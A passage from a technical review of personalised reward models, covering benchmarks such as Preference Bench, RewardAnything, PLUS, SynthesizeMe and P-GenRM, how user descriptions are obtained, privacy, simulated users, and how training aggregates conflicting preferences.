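| 2 | 78.0% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 37.0% | 80.1% |
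| 5 | 53.0% | 67.2% |

The users in profiles 3 and 4 want roughly the opposite of what the model would pick by default. To raise its accuracy from 31.3% to 81.5%, the model must have changed its choice on at least half of the pairs. It was about as accurate for these two users as for profile 1, whose tastes were closer to its default. Its worst result was for profile 5, where its default was no better or worse than chance. Its errors therefore don't seem to come mainly from sticking to its default. Some probably come from the labels, since GPT-4 Turbo matched only 73.8% of its own labels when it scored the responses one at a time.

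### Absurd and inverted instructions

A model can score high on Preference Bench without using the criterion supplied with each pair. Prometheus-2, which was trained to apply such criteria, scores 95.1% with the criterion and 95.0% without it.

Pitis and colleagues therefore replaced the criterion with the two odd requests mentioned earlier, for bad examples and for random ratings. A model that fully obeyed the request for bad examples would invert its usual ranking, so one that normally agrees with 90% of the labels should now agree with 10%. On Preference Bench, agreement with the original labels was:

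| Reward model | No criterion | Inverted criterion, if fully obeyed | Inverted criterion, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 95.0% | 5.0% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 88.3% | 11.7% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 91.6% | 8.4% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4% | 14.6% | 30.9% |
| Mistral reward model, before fine-tuning | 89.4% | 10.6% | 50.5% |
| Mistral reward model, after fine-tuning | 91.3% | 8.7% | 29.3% |

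The small Llama model barely reacted. Prometheus-2 scored highest of any model on the ordinary version of this test but was among the least obedient on the inverted version. Fine-tuning on reversals made the Mistral model about as obedient here as GPT-4 Turbo, although RPR's criteria describe only reasonable wishes, never a wish for bad work.

The fine-tuned model followed the same instruction much less well on Chatbot Arena pairs. Its agreement fell from 77.2% to 51.8%, while full obedience would have lowered it to 22.8%. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell to 39.3%. Part of the reason may be that the flaws in real chatbot answers are less obvious than those in Preference Bench's synthetic ones, which makes the worse answer harder to identify. That can't be the whole reason, because the fine-tuned model identifies the better answer in 77% of pairs, which also identifies the worse one.

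When asked for random ratings, a model should ideally agree with 50% of the Preference Bench labels. Prometheus-2 still agreed with 87.6%, while the fine-tuned model (54.2%) and GPT-4 Turbo (49.3%) were close to the ideal. The large Llama 3 Instruct model agreed with only 28.9%, but this may reflect a fair reading of an ambiguous instruction. The text also says that the response *should* be nonsensical, and a model that followed this part would prefer the worse response.

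Asking a model for random ratings is a useful test, though few users will want them, because it is easy to tell when the model has ignored the instruction. This is much harder to tell when the instruction is to prefer slightly more formal responses.

### Principles absent from training

None of this shows how a reward model handles a kind of request it wasn't trained on. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style. They used 150 to train their reward model, RewardAnything, and kept 50 for testing. Ten language models each generated a response to every test prompt, meant to follow the given principle. Four large models then scored and ranked the responses, and an algorithm kept the orderings that most of them supported. After two people checked every ranking, 1,002 remained, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

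RewardAnything agreed with 81.9% of those pairs, and its accuracy was similar across categories of principle, from 81.1% for structure to 84.2% for content. GPT-4.1, a far stronger model in general, got 82.5%, but it was also one of the four models whose judgements made up the answer key, so its score partly measures agreement with itself. RewardAnything learned from answers produced by the same kind of panel. The result shows that a small model can learn to read new principles much as large models do. The check by two people gives some assurance that people would read them the same way, though approving an existing ranking is easier than producing one.

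The 50 test principles are new sentences, but the same people wrote them and the training principles for the same five categories. Training on "Favor responses using clear, concise language" would prepare a model well for a test principle about jargon. A preference further from the training principles, such as a cook's insistence on one-pan recipes, would be a harder test.

Yu and colleagues also trained and tested a version with no principles at all, and it still got 67.4%. A model that knew nothing about what the user wanted could thus order two-thirds of the pairs correctly, presumably because stronger language models write better responses under almost any principle. So the description is worth about 14 points here. The figure varies widely between tests:

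| Test | Reward model | Without description | With description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Bench | Prometheus-2 | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| Yu and colleagues' unseen principles | RewardAnything | 67.4% | 81.9% |
| Multifaceted Bench | Mistral, fine-tuned on RPR | 51.7% | 78.7% |
| RPR scenarios | Mistral, fine-tuned on RPR | 51.1% | 96.2% |

Prometheus-2's 95.1% is nearly worthless as evidence of obedience, while the much lower 78.7% on Multifaceted Bench is quite good evidence.

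Yu and colleagues also used a written principle to correct a known bias, telling RewardAnything to put factual accuracy before style and length. They tested it on RM-Bench, a general test of reward models whose "hard" setting compares a correct, concise response with a wrong one that is longer and better formatted. RewardAnything scored 89.4% on the easy setting and 84.4% on the hard one, while an ordinary scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, fell from 89.3% to 52.6%. Principles with clear priorities and structured rules worked best.

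RewardAnything's overall score on RM-Bench, 86.4%, was the highest in that 2025 comparison. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists a newer scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, at 92.8%. This is progress in general judging but not necessarily in obeying descriptions, because RM-Bench applies one standard to every pair and a model can learn that standard in training without reading a description. The improvement does suggest that the other figures may be out of date. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all date from 2023 or 2024, and the gaps measured on them may well be smaller in current models. Checking this would require rerunning the contradicted pairs and the inverted instructions, since a higher average would not settle it.

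### Choosing better answers

Obeying the description matters because it should get people better answers. Lee and colleagues tested this with best-of-64 selection. Their reward model, trained on the Multifaceted Collection, chose among 64 answers from their assistant, Janus, to each of the 921 prompts in Multifaceted Bench. GPT-4 Turbo then graded each chosen answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric written for that prompt and its system message.

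Selection raised the average grade from 4.14 to 4.28, and from 4.24 to 4.31 for a version of Janus already trained directly on the preference pairs. These gains are modest for generating 64 times as much text, at about 16% and 9% of the distance to a perfect 5. With the first assistant, the average grade rose from 4.02 to 4.26 on prompts from FLASK but stayed at 4.41 on prompts from AlpacaEval.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from following the system message. A reward model that ignored the message and picked the best-written of 64 answers would probably raise the grade too. The grades also aren't very sensitive to the message. When Lee and colleagues hid the message from Janus, its grade fell only slightly.

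One comparison isolates the description better, but it tests the assistant instead of the reward model. Two versions of Janus were trained on responses written to suit particular system messages, but only one version's training data included the messages. That version scored 4.17, and the other scored 4.01. An equivalent test of selection would have the reward model choose among the same 64 answers twice, once with the user's system message and once without it. Any difference between the grades of the two chosen answers would be due to the description alone.

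## Getting a description from a real person

A reward model can follow its description perfectly and still rank the answers wrongly, because the description may not match what the user wants. In the tests of how well models follow descriptions, researchers supplied the description along with the pair of answers. A developer has to get the description from the user, who may have said little about their tastes or may later make choices that don't match what they said.

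### How a wrong description adds to the error

The bound from Pitis and colleagues that appeared earlier takes one step to derive. The total error is the true score gap $\Delta_c$ minus the reward model's estimate under a guessed description, $\hat\Delta_{\hat c}$. Adding and subtracting the estimate under the correct description, $\hat\Delta_c$, changes nothing:

$$\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c} = (\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c) + (\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c})$$

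The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so the total error is at most the size of the reading error (the first bracket) plus the size of the description error (the second bracket).

Suppose the true gap is 2.0. The model would estimate 1.5 under the true description but estimates −1.0 under the guessed one. The total error is 3.0, which equals the bound of 0.5 + 2.5. Five-sixths of the error comes from using the guessed description, so training the model to follow descriptions more closely would do little for this user.

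The two errors can also cancel. If the guessed description had produced an estimate of 1.9, the total error would be only 0.1, although the bound would allow 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. A wrong description will sometimes improve a score by luck, so a few correct rankings don't show that the description is right.

A model doesn't have to commit to one guess. Pitis and colleagues also bound the error of a model that considers several descriptions $z$ and gives each a probability $\hat p(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the true probability:

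$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; \sum_z p(z)\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z) - \hat p(z)|$$

In the example, a model that gives the true description a 70% chance and the wrong one 30% would estimate 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.75. It ranks the responses correctly, and its error is 1.25 instead of 3.0.

### How many choices reveal a profile

A reward model can apply a specific description more easily than a lasting user profile, but someone has to supply a new description for every prompt, whereas a profile can be reused. Pitis and colleagues conjectured this trade-off, and their reward model was less accurate with profiles. That loss of accuracy may be worth accepting if a profile is easy to obtain.

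They tested this with their five invented user profiles. GPT-4 Turbo labelled sets of 32 preference pairs as each user would. It then read between 2 and 32 of those choices and wrote a profile from them, which the fine-tuned reward model used to judge the test pairs:

| User | No profile | From 2 choices | From 8 choices | From 32 choices | Original profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 68.4% | 66.7% | 78.8% | 80.8% |
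| 2 | 78.0% | 86.4% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 55.5% | 66.9% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 37.0% | 51.2% | 67.8% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 5 | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 67.2% |
| Mean | 52.8% | 63.7% | 69.6% | 76.2% | 80.3% |

Pitis and colleagues conclude that 16 to 32 choices recover most of the benefit of the original profile. Based on the averages above, 32 choices recover 85% of it and two choices recover about 40%. Users 3 and 4, whose tastes oppose the model's default, saw most of the early gains, while user 1 gained less than two points from eight choices.

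These users' preferences are unusually easy to infer, because GPT-4 Turbo both played the user and wrote the inferred profile, and each RPR pair sets one clear criterion against another. Real people are less consistent; in the small experiment described earlier, participants repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. If we ignore the middle option on the scale and assume that each choice reflects a stable taste with probability $q$, two choices agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Setting this to 0.68 gives $q = 0.8$, so one choice in five would go against the person's taste.

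The majority of five such choices between short and long answers would still match the user's true preference 94% of the time. But length may matter in only one of a real user's last five choices, and the other four may depend on accuracy, tone or nothing in particular. So 32 choices is probably optimistic for real users.

### Asking the user

The most direct method is to have the user write the description. PRISM, a public dataset, allows a test of this with real people. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, answered questions about themselves and about how an AI system should behave, then chatted with about 20 language models and rated the answers. In a preliminary experiment for *P-GenRM*, OpenAI's model o3 predicted the choices in a 15% sample, given different information about the user:

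| What o3 received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 62.42% |
| The user's self-description | 63.22% |
| Age, religion, education and other demographic facts | 63.34% |
| The user's ratings of attributes such as fluency and safety | 63.63% |
| A profile that o3 inferred from past choices | 64.02% |
| The user's instructions for how the AI should respond | 64.24% |
| Inferred profile, ratings and instructions together | 66.17% |

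No single kind of information added as much as two points. In one sample self-description, the writer says they value "honesty and integrity above all", which may be true but doesn't help predict which of two honest answers they would prefer. Instructions about the AI's output relate more directly to the user's choice between answers. The differences between the middle rows are too small to rank the methods, though combining three of them seems to help.

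People may also describe their preferences wrongly. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, asked participants to write a paragraph about which email addresses a website should accept. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". On this task, the written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information, although the difference may be noise.

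Their alternative is an interview. GPT-4 questioned each person for up to five minutes, taking account of earlier answers, and then used the transcript to predict the person's answers to new questions. The researchers tried three kinds of interview:

- **Invented cases.** GPT-4 made up an example, such as an article about fusion cuisine, and asked whether the person would want to read it.
- **Yes-or-no questions.** For example, "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"
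- **Open questions.** GPT-4 asked about hobbies, for example, and why the person enjoyed them.

The study had 388 participants and three tasks: recommending articles, validating email addresses, and judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Li and colleagues measured the probability that GPT-4 assigned to each person's actual answer, and how quickly that probability rose during the interview. Interviews beat written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons on the final probability and in seven of ten when speed counted too. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on every task, though the difference was not statistically significant on the stealing task.

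Participants also found interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so. An interview can bring up cases the user hadn't considered, such as whether it matters that the bread belongs to a large corporation. The comparison of people's later answers showed no sign that the interviews had changed their views.

This is decent evidence for interviewing, but GPT-4 predicted yes-or-no answers within one narrow subject rather than ranking pairs of chatbot responses. Five minutes of questions about articles might reveal nothing about how the same person likes a medical answer explained.

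### Summarising the user's history

Many users won't sit through an interview, but they leave a record of conversations and choices. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) turns that record into a profile without training a new model for the user. This is difficult because a choice doesn't come with a reason. Someone who picks the shorter of two answers may have wanted brevity, or may have noticed a mistake in the longer one.

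The method therefore treats reasons as guesses and tests them:

1. A language model predicts which response the user chose and explains why. The system keeps only explanations that led to correct predictions. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some further choices it had held back.
2. The language model writes a profile from the surviving explanations.
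3. With the profile in view, the model goes through the choices again, and the system selects the past examples that are most useful for prediction.

A judge then receives the profile and the selected examples. Holding back some choices helps catch explanations that fit only the choices they were based on, but this check is weak when a user has made only 5 to 15 choices in total, because an explanation can do well on two or three held-back choices by chance.

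Ryan and colleagues tested the method on PersonalRewardBench, a test set they built from the choices of 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM users. They excluded people with fewer than five response pairs, and kept only prompts that GPT-4o-mini classified as open to personal taste and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. On the Arena pairs, the full method raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 53.7% to 61.6%. On PRISM the gain was smaller, from 52.8% to 55.2%.

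The selected examples may help more than the written profile. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the judge scored 56.7% on Arena with no information, 53.7% with only a profile, and 62.0% with either the examples alone or both. The margins of error are about four points, so the profile may not really have hurt, but there is no sign that it added anything to the examples. The smaller model benefited from profiles, especially when using a profile-writing prompt developed with the larger one.

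### Training the summariser and the reward model together

A general-purpose language model writes a summary that reads well, which may not be one that predicts choices. PLUS, the method of Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, trains the summariser on exactly that. The summariser reads a user's past conversations and writes a summary $z$. The reward model then uses $z$ to score two responses to a new prompt, of which the user chose $y_w$ over $y_l$. The summariser's reward is

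$$\log \sigma\big(r(z, x, y_w) - r(z, x, y_l)\big)$$

This reward is the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed. If the summary leads to the chosen response scoring 2 points higher than the rejected one, the reward is −0.13. If a vague summary leaves the two scores equal, the reward is −0.69, and if the chosen response scores 2 points lower, it is −2.13.

Training alternates between updating the summariser with the reward model fixed and training the reward model on the new summaries. The summariser never sees the new pair of responses, so it can't reveal which one the user preferred. GPT-4 may have done so when it wrote descriptions for Chatbot Arena choices it had already seen.

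Nam and colleagues paired a summariser with 3 billion parameters and a reward model with 0.5 billion. Most of the tests used artificial users. In one dataset, each user cares about either helpfulness or honesty; in another, they care about some subset of four attributes. A third trains on users who prefer talking about cats or dogs and tests on users who prefer rabbits or birds:

| What the reward model receives | Two types of user | Four attributes | Unfamiliar pets |
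|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 58.1% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| The whole history | 59.6% | 57.2% | 72.5% |
| Summaries from an untrained summariser | 59.9% | 56.9% | 85.8% |
| PLUS summaries | 69.4% | 62.1% | 93.7% |
| The user's true preference, stated in words | 69.1% | 70.6% | 100% |

The last row lets us separate the two errors in the bound. With two types of user, PLUS does as well as a model given a true description of the user, so the remaining errors come from reading the description or from the labels. With four attributes, a true description would add another 8.5 points, so the summaries miss or misstate some of what users want.

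A stronger summariser without joint training performed worse than a jointly trained one. With summaries from GPT-4o, even a larger reward model trained to use them scored only 59.3% on the first dataset. The printed examples suggest this is because untrained summarisers can miss the preference that matters. One wrote that a user prefers "short, factual information", when the only thing that mattered was which animal the answer discussed, while the trained summariser correctly reported an interest in cats.

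Joint training could teach the two models wording that only they can use, since the reward doesn't measure whether a summary is true or clear. But GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, also predicted PRISM users' choices better with PLUS summaries. When it used the summaries to write answers for 308 unfamiliar users, those answers beat its default ones 72% of the time. A reward model given the users' survey answers judged this comparison in place of the users.

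The results on real choices are much weaker. On new conversations with PRISM users from the training data, PLUS scored 62.9%, compared with 59.8% for a pooled reward model and 60.1% for one that reads the whole history. For people outside the training data, all the personalised reward models did poorly.

### Borrowing from similar users

*P-GenRM* writes a new profile for each prompt instead of keeping one per user. The generative reward model reads the prompt, the candidate responses and some of the user's past choices. It describes what this user probably wants in this situation, turns that into weighted criteria, and scores the responses. Training has three stages:

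1. **Imitation.** o3 writes example judgements using both the user's past choices and their stated preferences. The researchers filter these, and the model learns to imitate the ones that remain.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model now sees only a limited number of past choices and has to infer the user's preferences. It earns 1 point if the chosen response scores higher, plus up to half a point if another language model finds that its reasoning covers the preferences the user had stated (or synthetic ones where there were none). Badly formatted output costs 0.1.
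3. **Hard cases.** The share of difficult rejected responses gradually rises, and only the final verdict earns a reward.

In stage two, the model learns from users' stated preferences, but it doesn't need them when it is used. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the Arena half of PersonalRewardBench rose from 56.4% before training to 66.8% after stage one, 71.1% after stage two and 72.7% after stage three. On PRISM, its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 57.1%, 63.8% and 65.3% after the same stages.

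When the model is in use, it can also draw on similar users. Beforehand, the researchers convert the inferred preferences into embeddings, sort them into 50 clusters and refine the cluster centres using users' choices. The system assigns a new user to the nearest cluster and finds the most similar people. The model scores each response several times with the user's own history, writing a new profile each time, and once with the history of each similar person. It then averages each set of scores and adds the two averages to get the final score.

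So the similar users together count as much as the user. If response A averages 7 with the user's own profiles and 5 with the similar users' profiles, while response B averages 6 and 8, B wins by 14 to 12.

These are the published results for 8-billion-parameter models, with standard errors of about 2 points on Arena and usually under 1 on PRISM:

| Method | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
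| The same, with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM, one scoring | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 32 scorings with the user's own history | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 with the user's own history, 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 with the user's own history, 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Most of the improvement over an untrained judge comes from learning what this population prefers on average, which the pooled reward model does without identifying individual users. SynthesizeMe scores 2.6 points higher than the pooled model on one dataset and 0.4 points lower on the other. P-GenRM scores higher than the pooled model on both, so it probably extracts something specific to each user.

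Scoring repeatedly also helps, and the weighted bound suggests this is because several guesses at a user's preferences are safer than one. The benefit from similar users is less impressive. Adding eight of them gives roughly the same accuracy as 16 further scorings with the user's own history, with less computation. Adding 16 cancels the whole gain, and similar users alone are a poor guide to the user's preferences.

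Average accuracy can hide poor results for some groups of users. P-GenRM's accuracy ranges from 58% to 75% across clusters of PRISM users, which contain between 18 and 930 samples each. The mean over clusters is almost the same as the mean over samples, so accuracy isn't systematically lower for small clusters.

### A benchmark that mostly leaves out the user

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) has 2,830 items, each with a different user. Its main comparison gave most of the models only the question and the responses. The best accuracy it reports, 75.94%, is Gemini-3-Flash's score on lifestyle questions without the user's profile, so it doesn't measure how accurate the best current reward model is when given a profile. Weighted over all three subject areas, Gemini-3-Flash scored about 74.8%.

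The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that contains people's earlier questions and a rubric of what each person wanted covered in an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response to satisfy the rubric and another to avoid it. Human annotators scored the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 on the rubric and the second about 1.5.

According to the paper, a model that knows nothing about the user can be right three-quarters of the time because personal wishes often overlap with what most people want. For instance, advice on a problem at work is usually better if it covers talking to one's supervisor. General quality may also play a part, since annotators rated the rejected responses between 0.3 and 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. A simple classifier that counted only common words such as "the" and "of", and was trained on other items from the benchmark,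 also picked the right response 61 to 65% of the time.

When Gemini-3-Flash received the profile and the true rubric, its accuracy rose by over 20 points, to between 97.8% and 99.1%. It had an advantage because it had written the responses from those rubrics, but the gain is still large. In this test, the reading error is close to zero, and nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the description.

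In Section 4.3 of the paper, the model also gets the user's profile, which in this benchmark means ten of that person's earlier questions and the accompanying narratives. Pasting these into the input lowered the accuracy of standard reward models. They had learned from prompts and responses alone, and a person's earlier question about their garden doesn't show what they want from an answer about burnout. The researchers then trained a planner, a model that reads the history and the current question and writes a likely rubric. With the planner's rubric, accuracy recovered and was often higher than without a profile. A user's history seems to become useful only after it is turned into a description.

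Training reward models to use profiles gave mixed results. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the profile helped in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it helped in only 5, and the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy on lifestyle questions fell from 71.2% to 68.6%. This comparison is somewhat unclear because, according to the appendix, a Bradley-Terry model "without" the profile still receives some user context.

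Benchmark accuracy is also a weak predictor of how well a reward model chooses better answers. Among six scalar reward models, the one with the lowest accuracy in every subject was second best at picking from 16 candidate answers. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and success at picking answers was 0.26. That is higher than for the two halves of PersonalRewardBench, but with only six models it is almost no evidence.

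### Wrong and outdated profiles

When is a guessed profile worth using? Suppose a reward model picks the user's preferred response 60% of the time by default, 90% of the time with the right description, and 10% with one that says the opposite. If the guess is right with probability $q$, using it pays when

$$0.9q + 0.1(1 - q) > 0.6$$

which requires $q > 62.5\%$. If the default is already right 75% of the time, the guess has to be right more than 81% of the time. Profiles are therefore most useful where users disagree, and on prompts where most people want the same thing, even a fairly good guess can do harm. This may be part of the reason why raw profiles lowered scores on Personalized RewardBench.

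A profile can become outdated, for example when a beginner who wanted every term explained becomes an expert. The methods above do little about this. P-GenRM samples past choices at random, so an old choice is as likely to appear as a recent one, and Personalized RewardBench retrieves past questions by relevance. The PRISM test of PLUS assumes that a person's preferences stay the same from one conversation to the next, and it does not follow the same people over months or years.

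A single profile also can't reflect how a person's wishes change from one situation to the next. Writing a new profile for each prompt, as P-GenRM does, seems to help. With o3 as the judge on PRISM, prompt-specific profiles scored 63.9%, compared with 58.5% for a fixed SynthesizeMe profile. Some of that gain may come from the explicit weighted criteria that the prompt-specific method also requires. The method still can't detect when the history itself is out of date.

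Users could correct an outdated profile themselves. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users see their summaries and edit or delete parts, but don't test this.

### Privacy

Every method that learns from a user's history has to keep some of it. Nam and colleagues recommend removing sensitive information before training a summariser or a reward model on real users' data. This is harder than deleting names and addresses, because the sensitive information may also be useful. Somebody with an eating disorder may need answers about food to leave out calorie counts, but a profile that mentions the disorder reveals much more than one that only records a preference for short answers. The narrower instruction "Don't mention calories" would have the same effect and reveal less.

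Seemingly harmless answers can also reveal more when combined. Li and colleagues cite psychological research finding that small amounts of information about a person predict a wider range of their characteristics. In one of their interviews, GPT-4 asked whether the participant would read an article about yoga and mental health. A user might answer without thinking of it as a question about their health.

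Some of the most personal information seems to improve accuracy little. In the PRISM experiment with o3, a list of facts that included age, ethnicity, religion and marital status raised accuracy by 0.9 points. Ryan and colleagues found that demographics raised the accuracy of the two smaller Llama models by 1.3 and 3.3 points and slightly lowered that of the largest. Developers will probably learn more, at less risk, by asking users how long answers should be than by asking about their religion.

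P-GenRM could also reveal one user's history to another, because it uses past conversations from similar users when it scores answers for a given user. The model writes out its reasoning, so a deployment that displayed it could expose details from those conversations. Hiding the reasoning would prevent this, but then the user couldn't check it.

### How far simulated users resemble people

Researchers use simulated users because real ones are expensive and each makes only a few choices. The usual method is to give a language model a short biography and ask what that person would prefer. Li and colleagues found that this worked well for recommending articles and validating email addresses but not for moral judgements about stealing bread.

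Users simulated this way also agree with one another too much. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) had a reward model choose among eight good responses to each prompt on behalf of 1,000 written personas. For close to 90% of prompts, it chose the same response for more than half of the personas. The paper then built 1,000 users without biographies. Each user is a random weighting of ten existing reward models, and the weighted sum of their scores determines what that user prefers. More than half of these users preferred the same response on only about half of the prompts.

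Greater variety doesn't make the users more lifelike, and Zollo and colleagues say they don't claim to represent human behaviour faithfully. They compare their population with survey opinions from several demographic groups, and it scores between 0.831 and 0.838 for representativeness. But ada, an early OpenAI language model, scores between 0.807 and 0.833 on the same groups, so scoring well on this measure isn't difficult. A population can also have a realistic spread of opinions even if no individual in it is realistic. Each of these users applies one fixed formula to every prompt, whereas real people get tired and change their minds.

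PLUS outperformed a pooled reward model by 11.3 percentage points with two types of artificial user, but by 3.1 points with real people from PRISM.

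## Which conflicts separate descriptions remove, and which remain

If a reward model had an accurate description of every user and followed it perfectly, everyone in the 60/40 example could get the short or detailed answer they wanted without making anyone else's answer worse. The two groups conflicted only because pooled training gave them a single ranking.

Separate descriptions remove a disagreement only when each person can receive a different answer. Even then, the answer may matter to someone other than the person who asked for it.

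### Four conflicts that remain

**One answer has to serve many people.** Suppose a town council will send every household the same notice about new parking rules. With a description from each resident, a reward model can estimate how each of them would rank the drafts, which a pooled model can't do. But the council still has to pick one draft, and some residents will find it too long or too short. To choose, the council needs an aggregation rule, which turns several people's conflicting preferences into one choice. Adding up the residents' scores would give more weight to those whose scores differ most between drafts, but a wide gap doesn't show that a resident cares more.

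**The answer affects someone other than the user.** A landlord asks for a letter to a tenant and adds the description "Make it frightening enough that she moves out." A threatening letter would score well because the reward model received the landlord's preferences but not those of the tenant, who has to read it. Adding hers would help, but it would also create the same problem as in the council example, because two people would want different things from one letter. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, list disinformation, fraud and political persuasion among the possible malicious uses of personalised models.

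**The user gives no description.** A user might ask whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift without saying how long the answer should be. The reward model still has to rank a 53-word answer against a 356-word one, so it uses whatever default it learned in training.

**People disagree about what anyone may ask for.** Suppose a user wants answers that demean a neighbour's religion. Some people will object whether the developer refuses or allows such requests. Letting each user set their own limit would amount to having no limit. Some developers write their limits as a "constitution", a list of principles for the model to follow. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that such a list is a product of aggregating people's preferences, and that somebody still has to use discretion when its principles conflict.

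### The default is a pooled preference

In *Omni-Reward*, 78% of training pairs have no description, and the loss on those pairs is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on pooled labels. A reward model trained this way therefore acts as a pooled reward model whenever a user leaves the description blank. Halpern and colleagues describe pooled training as a form of aggregation that sets the trade-offs between people's values while obscuring the rule used to set them.

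The default also affects users who write a description, because no description covers every preference. A user who asks only for a friendly tone gets the default length. In the 60/40 population, the default is a short answer, which is wrong for 40% of the users who mentioned only tone.

It therefore matters whose judgements went into the default. Kirk and colleagues cite one dataset in which five contractors supplied half of the data and another in which about 20 workers supplied 80%. In *Omni-Reward*, the largest single source of ordinary pairs is RLAIF-V, a dataset built from AI feedback, so part of that default reflects the judgements of AI models rather than people.

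Where the labels come from can even change which way the default leans. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that when a user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, people on Chatbot Arena picked the more agreeable of two responses 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, people picked the more agreeable response 2.3 points less often. The prompts, responses and instructions also differed, so the annotators may not account for the whole gap. But a reward model trained on the Chatbot Arena data would probably learn to favour agreeing with such users, while one trained on Community Alignment probably would not.

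A default also creates more work for users whose tastes differ from it. They have to describe their preferences to get answers as suitable as those other users get without writing anything. Kirk and colleagues worry that this work will fall particularly on minority communities. An inferred profile reduces the work, but as the tests on real users showed, it's often a poor guide to what the person wants.

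### Choosing how often each description appears

Aggregation also returns when a developer uses the reward model to train an assistant. If description $c$ appears in a share $q(c)$ of the training examples, the assistant $\pi$ learns to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_c q(c)\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(c, x, y)\big]$$

minus the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point. The shares look like a technical detail, but they are weights on different kinds of user.

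An assistant that could perfectly distinguish the descriptions would find the best answer for each one separately, and their shares wouldn't affect the result as long as none was zero. Real assistants share parameters across descriptions and have limited training, so improving answers for one user can make them worse for another.

Suppose 30% of the training examples say "Keep it short, I'm on my phone" and 70% say "Keep it short, but include every step". The reward model favours a brief answer by 3 under the first description and a detailed one by 1 under the second. The assistant has learned to react only to the words "Keep it short", so it treats both descriptions alike. The average gap is

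$$0.3 \times 3 - 0.7 \times 1 = 0.2$$

in favour of the brief answer. With the penalty weight $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting odds, the best-scoring assistant gives the brief answer 88% of the time, although 70% of the descriptions call for the detailed one. The 30% win only because their gap is larger.

GRPO would have the opposite effect, because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. With only two possible answers, this makes the size of the gap between their rewards irrelevant. Ignoring the penalty, training would then favor the answer that scores higher under the more common description. The choice of training algorithm can therefore determine which users get the answer they like less, even if the reward model and everyone's preferences stay the same.

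Copying the proportions of descriptions in a synthetic dataset would not be neutral. In the Multifaceted Collection, the mix reflects what GPT-4 Turbo happened to write. In RPR, the two opposed criteria are equally likely even if almost every real user would care about only one of them. That balance makes sense for teaching a reward model to read descriptions, but it weights users arbitrarily when training an assistant.

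### Disagreements missing from the data

Omni-RewardBench excludes 23% of its original items because their criteria were unsuitable, and then another 15% because annotators could not agree on the better response. Annotators therefore disagreed on about $15/77$, or nearly one in five, of the items with a usable criterion. That is roughly 900 items, estimated from the 3,725 that remain.

The paper argues that explicit criteria limit differences of interpretation. That may explain why the annotators agreed on four-fifths of the items, but it doesn't explain why they disagreed on the rest. All three were doctoral students in computer science using the same criterion, and a more varied group would probably have disagreed more often. Because the benchmark leaves out the disputed items, it makes written criteria look more decisive than the annotators found them.

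Some of the disputes may have been slips, or details that one annotator missed. Others may have come from the wording of the criterion. One surviving criterion is that a response should discourage "unethical behavior". Two people could both write that and disagree about whether eating meat is unethical. If they ask for a dinner recipe, they want different answers, but the reward model receives the same description from both, so it has to give the same scores. It can only average their preferences, as pooled training does. More detailed descriptions would distinguish the two people, provided they realise what they disagree about.

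Other projects filter out disagreement too. Pitis and colleagues wanted labels that people would agree on, and Yu and colleagues kept the rankings that most of their judges supported. This is a sensible way to test whether a model follows a clear description, but the resulting datasets can't show how often people still disagree when the description is clear. Publishing each annotator's label would at least let researchers measure this, as it did for ordinary pairs in the data behind Zhang and colleagues' study of disagreement.

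### Three senses of pluralism

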